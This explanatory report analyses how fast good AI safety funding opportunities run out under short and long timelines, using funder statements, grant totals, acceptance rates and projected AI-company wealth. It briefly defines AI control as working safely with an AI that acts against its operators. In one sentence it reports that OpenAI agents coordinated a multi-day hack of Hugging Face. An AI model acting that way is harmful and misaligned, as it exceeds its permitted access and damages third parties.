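# How Quickly Good Funding Opportunities Run Out in AI Safety Under Short and Long Timelines

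## What it means for good funding opportunities to run out

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They test models for dangerous behaviour, look for ways to train and monitor them reliably, and study how governments and companies should handle them. AI companies pay for part of this work. Foundations and wealthy donors fund much of the rest through grants to nonprofits, university groups and individual researchers.

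These donors, like donors in other areas of charity, have to ask how much the next dollar will achieve once the best projects are funded. In AI safety, the answer also depends on when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. People in the field disagree about this, with some expecting it within a few years and others within decades. A grant that makes sense on one view can be close to useless on the other, and the supply of good grants may also differ between them.

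### A ranked list of projects

Suppose a donor has found six projects for the coming year and can somehow score the good each would do in points. (All the numbers are invented.) The donor ranks the projects by points per dollar and funds them from the top down.

| Project | Cost | Value in points | Points per $1M | Total spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Finish a half-built safety test | $1M | 20 | 20 | $1M |
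| B. Expand a proven research team | $2M | 24 | 12 | $3M |
| C. Run a summer training course | $1M | 8 | 8 | $4M |
| D. Start a new research group | $4M | 20 | 5 | $8M |
| E. Start a second, weaker group | $4M | 12 | 3 | $12M |
| F. Hold a large conference series | $8M | 8 | 1 | $20M |

Project D does as much good as project A, but it costs four times as much, so it waits its turn.

The *marginal return* is the good done by the next dollar. After spending $4 million on A, B and C, the donor has bought 52 points, an average of 13 per million. The next dollar goes to D, where it buys only 5 points per million. Quoting the average to a new donor would overstate the return on their donation by a factor of more than two. *Diminishing returns* means that the marginal return falls as total spending rises. In this list it falls at every step, from 20 points per million to 1.

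The *funding bar* is the lowest value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. With a bar of 4 points per million dollars, the donor funds A to D and stops at $8 million, however much money is left. That $8 million is the list's *absorptive capacity*, the amount that can be spent in a given period before the marginal return drops below the bar. Lowering the bar to 2 raises the capacity to $12 million for the same projects. A claim that AI safety "can absorb" some sum is therefore incomplete without a stated bar.

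"Running out" therefore nearly always means that the remaining opportunities fall below a funder's bar, though they may still do some good, as Project F does. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* argues that in a different field, organisations that promote effective giving, extra dollars may achieve less than in the early stages but still comfortably clear the bar.

A funder's bar for grants can change. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), sets a numerical bar for its global health grants. In July 2026 it was lowering that bar from 2,000x to 1,000x as it spent more. At 1,000x, a grant has to produce 1,000 of the organisation's own units of value per dollar, according to a fundraising letter reproduced in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

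It also matters whether a quality bar or a fixed budget limits total spending. If a donor has $4 million and spends it all, the total is no evidence of how much money the field could use well. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* planned for roughly $40 million over five months and offered substantially more if the applications were good enough. When a quality bar limits spending in this way, the total is some evidence of how many good projects applied.

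Capacity depends on the time period because organisations can only grow so fast. The letter in Mowshowitz's post gives a clear example, though it comes from Balsa Research, a tiny nonprofit that campaigns against an American shipping law and doesn't work on AI safety. With $250,000, Balsa could carry on mostly as it is and hire an editor. With $650,000, it could hire analysts at about $150,000 each and grow as much as it thinks is realistic in twelve months. If a donor gave it $5 million for the same year, most of the money would go unspent that year.

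### Timelines, and two meanings of "faster"

A *timeline scenario* is an assumption about when transformative AI will arrive, such as by the end of 2027 or by 2045. *Short-timeline work* is useful mainly if transformative AI arrives within a few years, and *long-timeline work* is useful mainly if it takes a decade or more to arrive.

Some current programmes suit short timelines and others suit long ones. For short timelines, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists a prize of $5–20 million for getting the leading AI companies to inspect one another for security risks before they release models. Work on AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its operators, also fits short timelines, because a method that suits today's systems has to reach the companies while they still use those systems. Doctoral fellowships suit long timelines because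 their holders need years to become independent researchers, as does a grant round for human self-enhancement, which might take decades to matter. This sorting is an inference from what each programme does.

Many grants fall between the short-timeline and long-timeline categories. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes one team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams divide the work by theme and hedge across timelines. The head of that grantmaking thinks most of it is worth doing even if timelines are long. No one can therefore split the published totals neatly into short-timeline and long-timeline grants.

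Donors sometimes say that returns "diminish faster" for one kind of work than for another. They can mean that the marginal return falls by a larger proportion each time spending doubles, a rate that mathematical models represent with a single number called the returns exponent. They can also mean that less money can go in before the marginal return falls to the bar.

The two can differ. Suppose funders have already spent $1 million on each of two fields, X and Y, and the bar is 10 points per million dollars.

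- In field X the next dollar earns 100 points per million, and each doubling of spending halves that rate. The rate reaches the bar when total spending hits $10 million.
- In field Y the next dollar earns 12 points per million, and each doubling cuts the rate by only a quarter. The rate reaches the bar at about $1.6 million.

Returns fall proportionally faster in X, but Y runs out of fundable projects long before X does because Y's returns started only just above the funding bar.

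A donor choosing between X and Y needs to know the height of each curve at current spending as well as its slope. The next $7 million or so should all go to X, even though its returns fall steeply, because until then its marginal return stays above Y's 12 points. After that, the donor should divide the money so that the two marginal returns stay equal. Coefficient Giving reasons the same way about its own bar and that of GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose recommendations it funds. In its reasoning, as long as the two bars differ, moving money toward the higher one does more good without increasing total spending.

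### A list that grows

So far the list of projects has been fixed. That is a fair approximation within a single year, because few new people or organisations that could use the money will appear in that time. Over several years the list can grow, partly because of earlier spending. For example, funding project C, the training course, could produce the person who founds a better version of project E three years later.

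A small early grant can help create a much larger funding opportunity later. In August 2023, four people gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an alignment research organisation, through regranting, in which a funder gives chosen individuals a budget to make grants on its behalf. Timaeus grew and eventually merged with Resolution, a new organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) tells this story to raise money and says openly that it is looking at a few successes, so it doesn't show how often early grants lead to such opportunities.

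Searching can also add good opportunities to the list. Coefficient Giving's bar for global health was about 2,100x in 2023. By December 2025, its main funder's assets had risen by roughly half, but the bar had fallen only to about 2,000x. If the list had been fixed, one would expect a larger drop, because the extra money would have gone to less cost-effective grants. Coefficient Giving attributes the small drop partly to a search since 2019 that found more cost-effective grants.

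This kind of growth takes time. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. How much the list of funding opportunities can grow therefore depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. A donor who expects it by the end of 2027 has about a year left and faces a nearly fixed list, while one who expects it in 2045 can spend money now to make the later list longer.

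### Who pays, and how much

Manifund's bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, is the fullest current list of funders. Manifund is itself a small funder, and many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation, mainly the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
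| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with a focus on Asia and Europe | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's grant rounds, with Moskovitz as second funder in 2026 | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform on which several donors share evaluators | $0 | $45M |
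| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for time-sensitive gaps | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes fast, small grants | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German fund for individuals and young organisations | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | Open platform for public proposals and regranting | $6M | $8M |
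| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums include some money twice, because a few of these funders give to one another, and both exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

The 2026 figure is the less certain of the two. By 1 November the OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its grants for AI resilience, the programme that includes its safety work. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's "up to $100m" also covers causes such as animal welfare. Funding has still grown. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. (Manifund's higher figure for 2025 adds up two of its funds and uses a different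 definition of what counts.) In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

AI safety spending was tiny a decade ago. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts the total at $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites estimates of about $40 million for 2019 and between $10 million and $50 million for 2020. Its figures for 2023 are $46 million from Open Philanthropy, about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund.

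These counts define the field differently, so the growth rate is rough, but spending doubled about eight times from 2014 to 2025. Over that many doublings, the result depends heavily on how fast marginal returns fall. If each doubling halved the marginal return, as in field X, a dollar in 2025 would do about one three-hundredth as much good as a dollar in 2014. If each doubling cut it by a quarter, as in field Y, the 2025 dollar would still do about a tenth as much. Both calculations assume that the list of projects did not change over those eleven years, but it plainly did.

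*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models the expected wave of AI wealth and separates how much money could reach the field from how much the field could use well. The second amount corresponds to absorptive capacity.

### Why nobody can plot the curve

If a donor had a real version of the six-project table, they could see at what point good opportunities run out. Real funders know what each project costs but mostly have to guess its value.

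Lightcone Commons tells prospective donors that there are very few reliable proxies for the quality of a grant, that applicants have every incentive to oversell themselves, and that it is often very hard to tell how much more money an organisation could use. Coefficient Giving's post on AI grants also mentions a bar but, unlike the global health bar, gives no number for it. There is no agreed way to measure a slightly lower chance of catastrophe, whereas deaths and illnesses can be counted.

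Measuring the marginal return on funding would require comparing the last projects above the cut with the first ones below it, but data on the rejected projects is largely missing. *Announcing Trace* introduces a database of more than 4,500 grants, worth $2.8 billion and going back to 2003. It records the grants that funders made (with rough estimates where a funder publishes nothing) but not the proposals they turned down. Funders also rarely check whether a rejected project went ahead on other money or what it achieved.

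Spending is also a crude measure of effort. The Centre for Effective Altruism noted that when a researcher moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI, the researcher's cost in its figures rose about tenfold, though their impact may not have risen as much. Work also lags behind grant awards. For one set of grants awarded in 2015, the Centre assumed that recipients spent nothing that year and still had about a third of the money after 2017.

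Even with good measurements, it would be hard to tell how quickly returns diminish, because the list of projects changes along with the budget. Tracing the curve of returns would require seeing the same list under two different budgets. Between 2023 and 2026 budgets rose several-fold, but AI also changed and brought new problems. In 2026 OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a grant-funded nonprofit, helped to investigate. No donor in 2023 could have listed that investigation as a project to fund. If the next dollar does as much good now as it did then, returns may have barely diminished, or they may have fallen steeply while new needs raised the whole curve.

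The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from funders' accounts of their own grantmaking, records of applications and awards, the sudden loss of one large funder's money when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, surveys and interviews about shortages of people, cost data, and mathematical models.

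## What funders have said about a shortage of projects

Funders and their advisers have reported a surplus of money twice in recent years. The reports in 2021 and 2022 were mostly about effective altruism as a whole, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, which has supplied many of AI safety's donors and researchers. The 2026 reports are about AI safety itself, and much of the money has not arrived yet.

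### More money than people in 2021

In July 2021 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion of their wealth to effective altruism, but warned that the figure could easily be off by $10 billion (80,000 Hours, *Is effective altruism growing?*, 2021). Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion of it and FTX's founders for $16.5 billion. The movement was spending about $420 million a year across all its causes, or roughly 1% of the committed wealth.

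Todd argued that the money had grown faster than the number of people who could use it, and he called the difference a "funding overhang". He illustrated it with numbers he described as semi-made-up, taking the income that the committed money could produce indefinitely at 2% a year and subtracting the cost of employing 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
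| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Income at 2% a year | $200M | $1,000M |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30% of them | $75M | $225M |
| Overhang per year | $125M | $775M |

This calculation compares wealth with wages. It doesn't include projects or estimate what the next dollar would achieve, so it can't show that the marginal return was low. The 2021 overhang also disappears if each person costs about $440,000. Removing FTX's $16.5 billion still leaves an overhang of about $445 million a year, yet AI safety projects were short of money in 2023, after FTX had collapsed.

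Todd thought the overhang lay in efforts to build the movement itself and in longtermist work, which aims to protect the distant future and includes AI safety. He found it less obvious in global health. He said AI safety was slow to absorb money because it had no conventional research community to start from, whereas biosecurity already had one that funders could pay. He thought the movement lacked people who could think of large projects, run them or evaluate them. He would typically have chosen one more person who fitted such a role well over a donor giving $3 million a year, and often over one giving $10 million.

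In May 2022, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, wrote more broadly in *EA and the current funding situation* that the movement had done very well at raising "potential funding" for its main causes. The word "potential" matters because his examples included assets that donors had not yet given away, such as the $14 billion that Open Philanthropy could draw on two years earlier. Todd later decided that talking about a "funding overhang" had probably been a mistake. In a note to an October 2021 talk, reproduced in 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he explained that a large amount of available funding doesn't make it easy to raise money.

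Part of the gap also came from Open Philanthropy's choice to limit its spending. It made about 60% of the grants in Todd's spending figure. Todd says it reached $200–300 million a year in 2017, then deliberately stayed at that level for several years to evaluate its progress and hire staff before growing further. A funder that stops growing for those reasons will build up unspent money no matter how many good projects apply.

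A later comment by Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, is closer to direct evidence. He wrote it no later than March 2025, and agreed with a critic that a shortage of grantmakers had held back his programme too much over the previous year or two. But he added that when his team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent, "shovel-ready" grants it found.

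This is better evidence than Todd's sum because it concerns AI safety specifically and comes from people who looked for projects to fund. Still, the team that looked was short of staff, and "excellent" and "shovel-ready" are demanding conditions. They rule out decent projects, as well as brilliant ideas that need six months of development.

### More money than organisations in 2026

In August 2026 EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of many donors, launched the Transformative AI Fund on the premise that the field doesn't have enough organisations. EA Funds argues that putting money to use requires organisations that can hire people and run projects. AI safety has plenty of courses and fellowships for developing people, but much less to help anyone start an organisation.

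EA Funds expects reliable early money to increase the number of founders, because anyone thinking of starting an organisation has to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. It says a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs.

The new fund expects to make grants mostly below $150,000. It started with about $1 million and believes it could place several times more. EA Funds is therefore reporting both a shortage of organisations that could take large sums and a surplus of small projects that it can't yet afford. A field can run out of good $20 million grants while good $25,000 grants go unfunded, in which case a single figure for how much money the field can absorb will mislead small donors.

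Coefficient Giving is looking for founders at a much larger scale. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for new AI safety initiatives launched in September 2026, describes top talent as the bottleneck. The funder is using talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant:

- $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months
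- $2 million to $20 million to launch and grow an organisation over 18 to 36 months
- $20 million to more than $200 million for exceptional founding teams, or for established organisations that want to expand

A funder that pays people to find founders probably believes that founders are scarce. But this was its first such call, and it said it didn't know how much interest to expect. Even the shortest launch grant would run into 2028 if it began in autumn 2026, so a donor who expects transformative AI by the end of 2027 should count only part of its value.

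In its post on scaling up, Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main thing preventing it from having more impact. If so, some projects above its funding bar may be waiting for a grantmaker to find or assess them. It also says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests a shortage of workers more than of ideas. It expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", in favour of its most important bets. A donor with a lower bar could fund some of the rejected proposals.

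People in the field disagree about how much the number of grantmakers matters. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to deploy because there are too few grantmakers. (The article discloses that its author used to work for Coefficient Giving and that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder.) Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, adds that grantmakers not only assess incoming proposals but also create grants, for example by headhunting founders. On that view, hiring grantmakers adds projects to fund as well as speeding up decisions.

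In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, however, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, doubts that "evaluator hours" are the largest bottleneck to spending billions of dollars well. He puts more weight on the field's ability to notice important considerations that others have overlooked and then act on them. The fund made more than 820 mostly small grants from 2017 until Parikh and his colleagues decided to close it in 2026.

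Parikh thinks full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that ability, because people who do it full-time spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. They therefore rarely know any area well enough to back an unfashionable idea confidently. His fund relied mainly on people who did other work and made grants part-time.

If Hazell is right, an additional grantmaker would find projects that no one had proposed, whereas if Parikh is right, they would mostly move money faster into projects that funders already understand, and the marginal return would fall as they did so. Neither offers a count of projects that would settle the question, but Parikh gives one small piece of evidence that good projects had not run out at the scale of a few million dollars. The Long-Term Future Fund planned to give about $2.8 million of its remaining money to existing applicants and other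 projects within its scope, and he said that it could do so without significantly lowering its bar.

### The money they expect

The most widely quoted forecast comes from Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff, in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (May 2026), estimates that AI wealth will add $37–100 billion a year in "intended" giving. She adds up three pools of money:

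- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, which was worth $850 billion, so its stake was worth about $220 billion.
- Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was worth $900 billion. She assumes that its seven co-founders own 13% of it, and they have pledged 80% of their wealth, which comes to about $90 billion.
- She puts the charitable funds of Anthropic's employees at about $60 billion.

The total is $370 billion. If the owners wanted to spend 10% of it a year, that would be $37 billion. The upper figure assumes that both companies double in value and that donors aim to spend 15% a year.

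The estimate depends as much on the 10% payout rate as on the valuations. Ransohoff chose 10% because American foundations pay out an average of 5–9% a year and donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors recommend grants over time) pay out 20–25%. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave away only about 1–1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield roughly $4–6 billion a year. The contributor also thinks the estimate could be far too low.

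Anthropic went public in November 2026, which replaced some of these guesses with market prices. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and reached a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways Anthropic's shares could become donations.

| Source | Approximate value | How firm it is | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has already put 5% of its shares into the fund, which it owns | No timetable yet |
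| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $23 billion from employees and $53 billion in matching shares, at $95 a share | Employees have pledged shares through a company programme | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Revocable and not legally binding | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

Together these come to about $260 billion, compared with the $150 billion that Ransohoff attributed to Anthropic in May. Using the new figure in her calculation, with OpenAI's value unchanged, raises her lower estimate from $37 billion to about $48 billion a year. The employees could also give more than they have pledged, since about 5,300 of them reportedly hold $232 billion in shares, ten times their pledges (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*).

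Very little of this money has reached anyone. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and that nonprofits aren't counting on an immediate windfall. Employees who put their shares into donor-advised funds could wait even longer to pass the money on to nonprofits, because these funds have no annual payout requirement. Anthropic has pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local causes. It has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, but none of these three commitments is for AI safety.

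No one knows how much money will eventually go to AI safety. Ransohoff's figures cover all causes, and charities in areas such as global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. She suspects that much of the early money will go to reducing risks, including those from AI. Even a small fraction would be large for the field. If 5% of $37 billion went to AI safety, it would roughly match the total that the funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in 2026.

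The delay matters more under short timelines. If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, employees' donations would have about seven months to reach organisations, pay for new staff and produce results, and donations from the shares co-founders sell later would have only weeks. If it arrives in 2045, a delay of a year hardly matters. The expected windfall should therefore do more to use up the best long-timeline opportunities than the best short-timeline ones, though this is an inference from when people can sell.

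Funders with money from other sources can reduce the delay by spending it early. Coefficient Giving did this in global health in 2026, when it raised its planned support for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expected other donors to give more later. EA Funds wants a similar surge in funding for AI safety.

Funders could also lose much of their money. In 2021 Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to fall that far within two years. One of the roughly five people who commented on Chen's questions reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher, if anything. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth tied to AI.

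Another commenter suggested that such a crash might be acceptable, because funding would be worth much less if it happened. That seems reasonable for work aimed at the next few years, but the reasoning is weaker for long-timeline work. A crash would probably accompany slower progress in AI, so donors would lose money in the scenario where decade-long projects have time to produce results.

### Why a funder may find too few projects

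Funders see more proposals than anyone else, so their impressions deserve some weight, but they judge those proposals by their own standards. Ransohoff is unusually clear that the shortage she describes is of projects the new donors would find compelling. She thinks American charities, which already receive about $600 billion a year, could probably absorb another $50 billion without much trouble.

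She expects those donors to favour founders with excellent records in technology and to be wary of people from traditional philanthropy. A donor with those preferences will find fewer acceptable founders in the same set of applications. Preferences about ideas can have the same effect. EA Funds observes that early-stage funders often decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it. It takes applications from anyone partly because it expects many of its best grants to be for things it wouldn't have known to ask for.

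Legal limits can also reduce the number of projects a funder considers. The Long-Term Future Fund operated within the Centre for Effective Altruism, and many of the grants that most excited Parikh carried legal risk for that charity. They included grants to individuals, companies and groups working close to policy and advocacy. He writes that, over time, he began to narrow the range of grants he would consider because of the charity's constraints. Someone who saw only the fund's awards might conclude that few such projects existed.

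Each of these speakers also has a stake in the answer. EA Funds makes seed grants and says that the field needs more new organisations, while 80,000 Hours gives career advice and says that the field needs more grantmakers. Their agreement about a shortage is therefore weaker evidence than the same view from people who aren't raising money or recruiting. They may well have chosen their work because they already held these views, so their stake doesn't show that they are wrong.

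The shortage may also depend on the kind of work. Some people in AI safety say technical research is now well funded while political advocacy is short of money. Parikh's experience suggests one possible reason. American law restricts political activity by charities, so money in a charitable fund can't move freely from research to lobbying. Lightcone Commons accepts applications from groups that may lobby, which should help a little.

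The published totals don't answer the question. Coefficient Giving, for example, doesn't list advocacy separately in its AI safety figures. In one large public gift, Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give the same amount to all its grantees that year.

Even if advocacy is short of money, it may not be able to use much more. The essay *the absorption problem*, by someone who has spent two decades on political and corporate campaigns, warns that advocacy can have unintended consequences that grow with its scale. Its example from outside politics is microfinance, or small loans to poor people. Studies found mostly neutral or slightly positive effects on borrowers, but philanthropy also helped create a commercial industry that pushed some very poor people deeper into debt. If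 something similar happened in AI politics, additional spending could do net harm.

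## What applications and awards show about the supply of projects

Application records can partly check funders' claims about a shortage of projects. The most useful records come from funders with more money than they could easily spend, because a tight budget can't explain their rejections. The Future Fund, which gave away FTX money to improve humanity's long-term prospects, was in that position in the spring of 2022.

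The FTX Future Fund launched at the end of February and treated its first year as a series of experiments in giving money away quickly. In June it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). AI received 76 of them, more than any other area, but only $20 million. Work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million through 30 grants.

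### Three ways of finding projects

The fund used three channels over the same few months, so its results are unusually easy to compare.

| Channel | How it worked | Grants | Total | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Anyone could apply for three weeks | 69 | $27M | 15 grants, $5M |
| Regranting | More than 100 people had budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each | 168 | $31M | 60 grants, $11M |
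| Staff-led grants | The fund's staff chose projects they had come across | 25 | $73M | 1 grant, $5M |

The open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted about 4% of them. It had published lists of projects it wanted, hoping that founders from outside effective altruism, such as technology entrepreneurs, would start them, but few did. Most of the applications that interested the fund came from people in the movement or already working in its areas. The fund had also asked for projects that could grow very large. It wanted them to start small and expand after showing results, but some applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars at once.

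The fund concluded that the call had gone somewhat worse than expected, though the return on money and staff time was still reasonable. It thought its other activities produced more than twice as much value for the same amount of its time. (A commenter asked whether that comparison counted the regrantors' time as well.)

Another commenter objected that three weeks is too short for someone with a full-time job and no ties to the movement to work out a fundable idea. If that's right, the poor response from new founders is weak evidence of how many exist. A third reader, who followed FTX's founder on Twitter and was applying for a fellowship elsewhere, heard of the fund only in mid-April, after the call had closed. Both problems matter less for people who already worked on AI safety, since they were more likely to know of the fund and to have a project in mind. Even with them, the call led to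 only 15 AI grants, although some of these people may already have had money from Open Philanthropy or a regrantor.

Of its funding channels, the fund was most excited about regranting. It believed it would otherwise have missed most of the regrants, and that they were about as good as its other grants. In one case, a regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a job at a law firm. Counts of applications leave out people found this way.

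Yet more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. The fund had set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial that began in April, and regrantors had used $31 million by mid-June. At that pace, they would have left about a quarter of the money unspent. Many of those who made no grants may have known of nothing worth funding, or they may just have been busy.

The staff-led grants accounted for the most money, but the fund didn't expect them to grow much and thought other funders would have paid for most of the best projects anyway. About 40% of the $73 million went to two organisations, Longview Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Longview's $15 million was for making its own grants, so Longview still had to find projects to fund.

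Large AI projects were rare in all three channels. The single staff-led AI grant was worth about $5 million, and a regrantor gave another $5 million to Ought, which was building a language-model research assistant. If the fund counted Ought under AI, as seems likely, the other 74 AI grants shared about $10 million. A funder with money to spare therefore found plenty of small AI projects but hardly any large ones, though Open Philanthropy may already have been funding those.

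### Why a low acceptance rate is ambiguous

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched a funding call devoted entirely to AI safety. The call, named the Alignment Project, pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5% of applications.

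Neither 4% nor 7.5% measures how good the applications were. Two funders could each receive 1,000 proposals and accept 40, a rate of 4%, for different reasons. The first has enough money for 200 grants but finds only 40 good proposals, while the second finds 400 good proposals but has enough money for only 40. If a donor gave each of them another $1 million, the first would have to spend it on something it considers weak, while the second could fund a project about as good as the last one it accepted.

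The Future Fund looks more like the first funder, but its 4% acceptance rate makes the pool look weaker than it was. A large majority of the applications had little to do with the fund's goals, and staff rejected them quickly. First reviewers gave 20% of all applications a score of at least 6 out of 10, meaning the proposal deserved fairly close consideration. The fund accepted 18% of those. These percentages imply that about 340 applications scored 6 or more and that they received roughly 60 of the 69 grants. About 390 more scored at least 4 but less than 6, and only about five of them received grants.

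That leaves around 280 proposals that a reviewer thought worth a close look but the fund declined, even though it could have paid for more. Some were probably decent projects that fell below its bar. Others may have been declined partly because the fund was rushed, since it had promised most applicants a decision within 14 days and found that borderline cases took up much of its time.

The Long-Term Future Fund had much less money and a much higher acceptance rate. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it accepted 263 of 878 applications (30%) and awarded about $9.1 million. It drew different applicants and made far smaller grants, averaging about $35,000. The rate also depends on which applications one counts. One manager, apparently writing in 2022, put the fund's acceptance rate at about 50%, excluding applications it had rejected without a full review.

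The Alignment Project funded 59% of its shortlisted proposals. The institute doesn't say whether it rejected the other 41% for quality or for lack of funds. The budget grew from just over £15 million at launch to £27 million when the awards were announced, partly because OpenAI added £5.6 million. It would be useful to know which of the 60 funded projects would have been rejected under the original budget, and how they compare with the rest.

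Still, the winners include the kind of people the Future Fund had hoped to reach. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the results of AI training easier to predict. Established academics are used to research calls, so they may respond better to one than entrepreneurs do to a request for new charities. The institute also helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, so the final number of fundable proposals was partly a result of its own work.

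Acceptance rates can also fall because applying has become easier. The Robertson Trust, a Scottish charitable funder that doesn't work on AI safety, paused new applications for its large grants in May 2026. Its *Relaunching our Large Grants* (2026) describes more AI-generated applications, lower quality and a falling success rate. If the same is happening in AI safety, acceptance rates could drop with no change in the number of good projects.

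Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grants programme, which covers many causes, made 42 awards from 654 applications, or about 6%. The organiser thought many of the rejected ideas were great, and said that some were turned down because there wasn't enough money and others because nobody could assess them in enough depth. More money would help only the first group, because the second needs more or better evaluators.

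### Scores on both sides of the line

Funders rarely publish the proposals they narrowly reject, but in August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published fictional examples based on real applications. Its managers score each application from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average passes a threshold. Two of them ranked the previous six months of applications by score and added up the costs, starting from the top. They then picked applications at random from each part of the ranking and blended them into the examples.

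| Money for six months | Score needed | A grant that this money would add |
|---|---|---|
| $1M | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to spend a year on a new way of studying how AI models work inside |
| $5M | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to test AI models for safety with a senior researcher |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to change research field, after an earlier grant for retraining had produced little |
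| $10M | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a doctoral student to present a paper that the managers don't think is especially important |

The example grants get noticeably weaker as the budget doubles from $5 million to $10 million. The example at $5 million is a promising graduate working with a senior partner, while the one at $10 million is travel money for a paper that doesn't excite the fund's managers. That is a fairly quick decline for one small fund over six months with a fixed set of applicants.

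The scores can't show how quickly good opportunities run out, because they don't measure value. Managers mostly use them to judge whether a grant reaches the funding threshold, so a score of 4 doesn't mean a project is twice as good as one that scores 2, and scores far from the threshold are imprecise. The exercise also assumes that applications would be no better if the fund had more money. The managers said that with $10 million they might have looked for better projects instead of working down the list.

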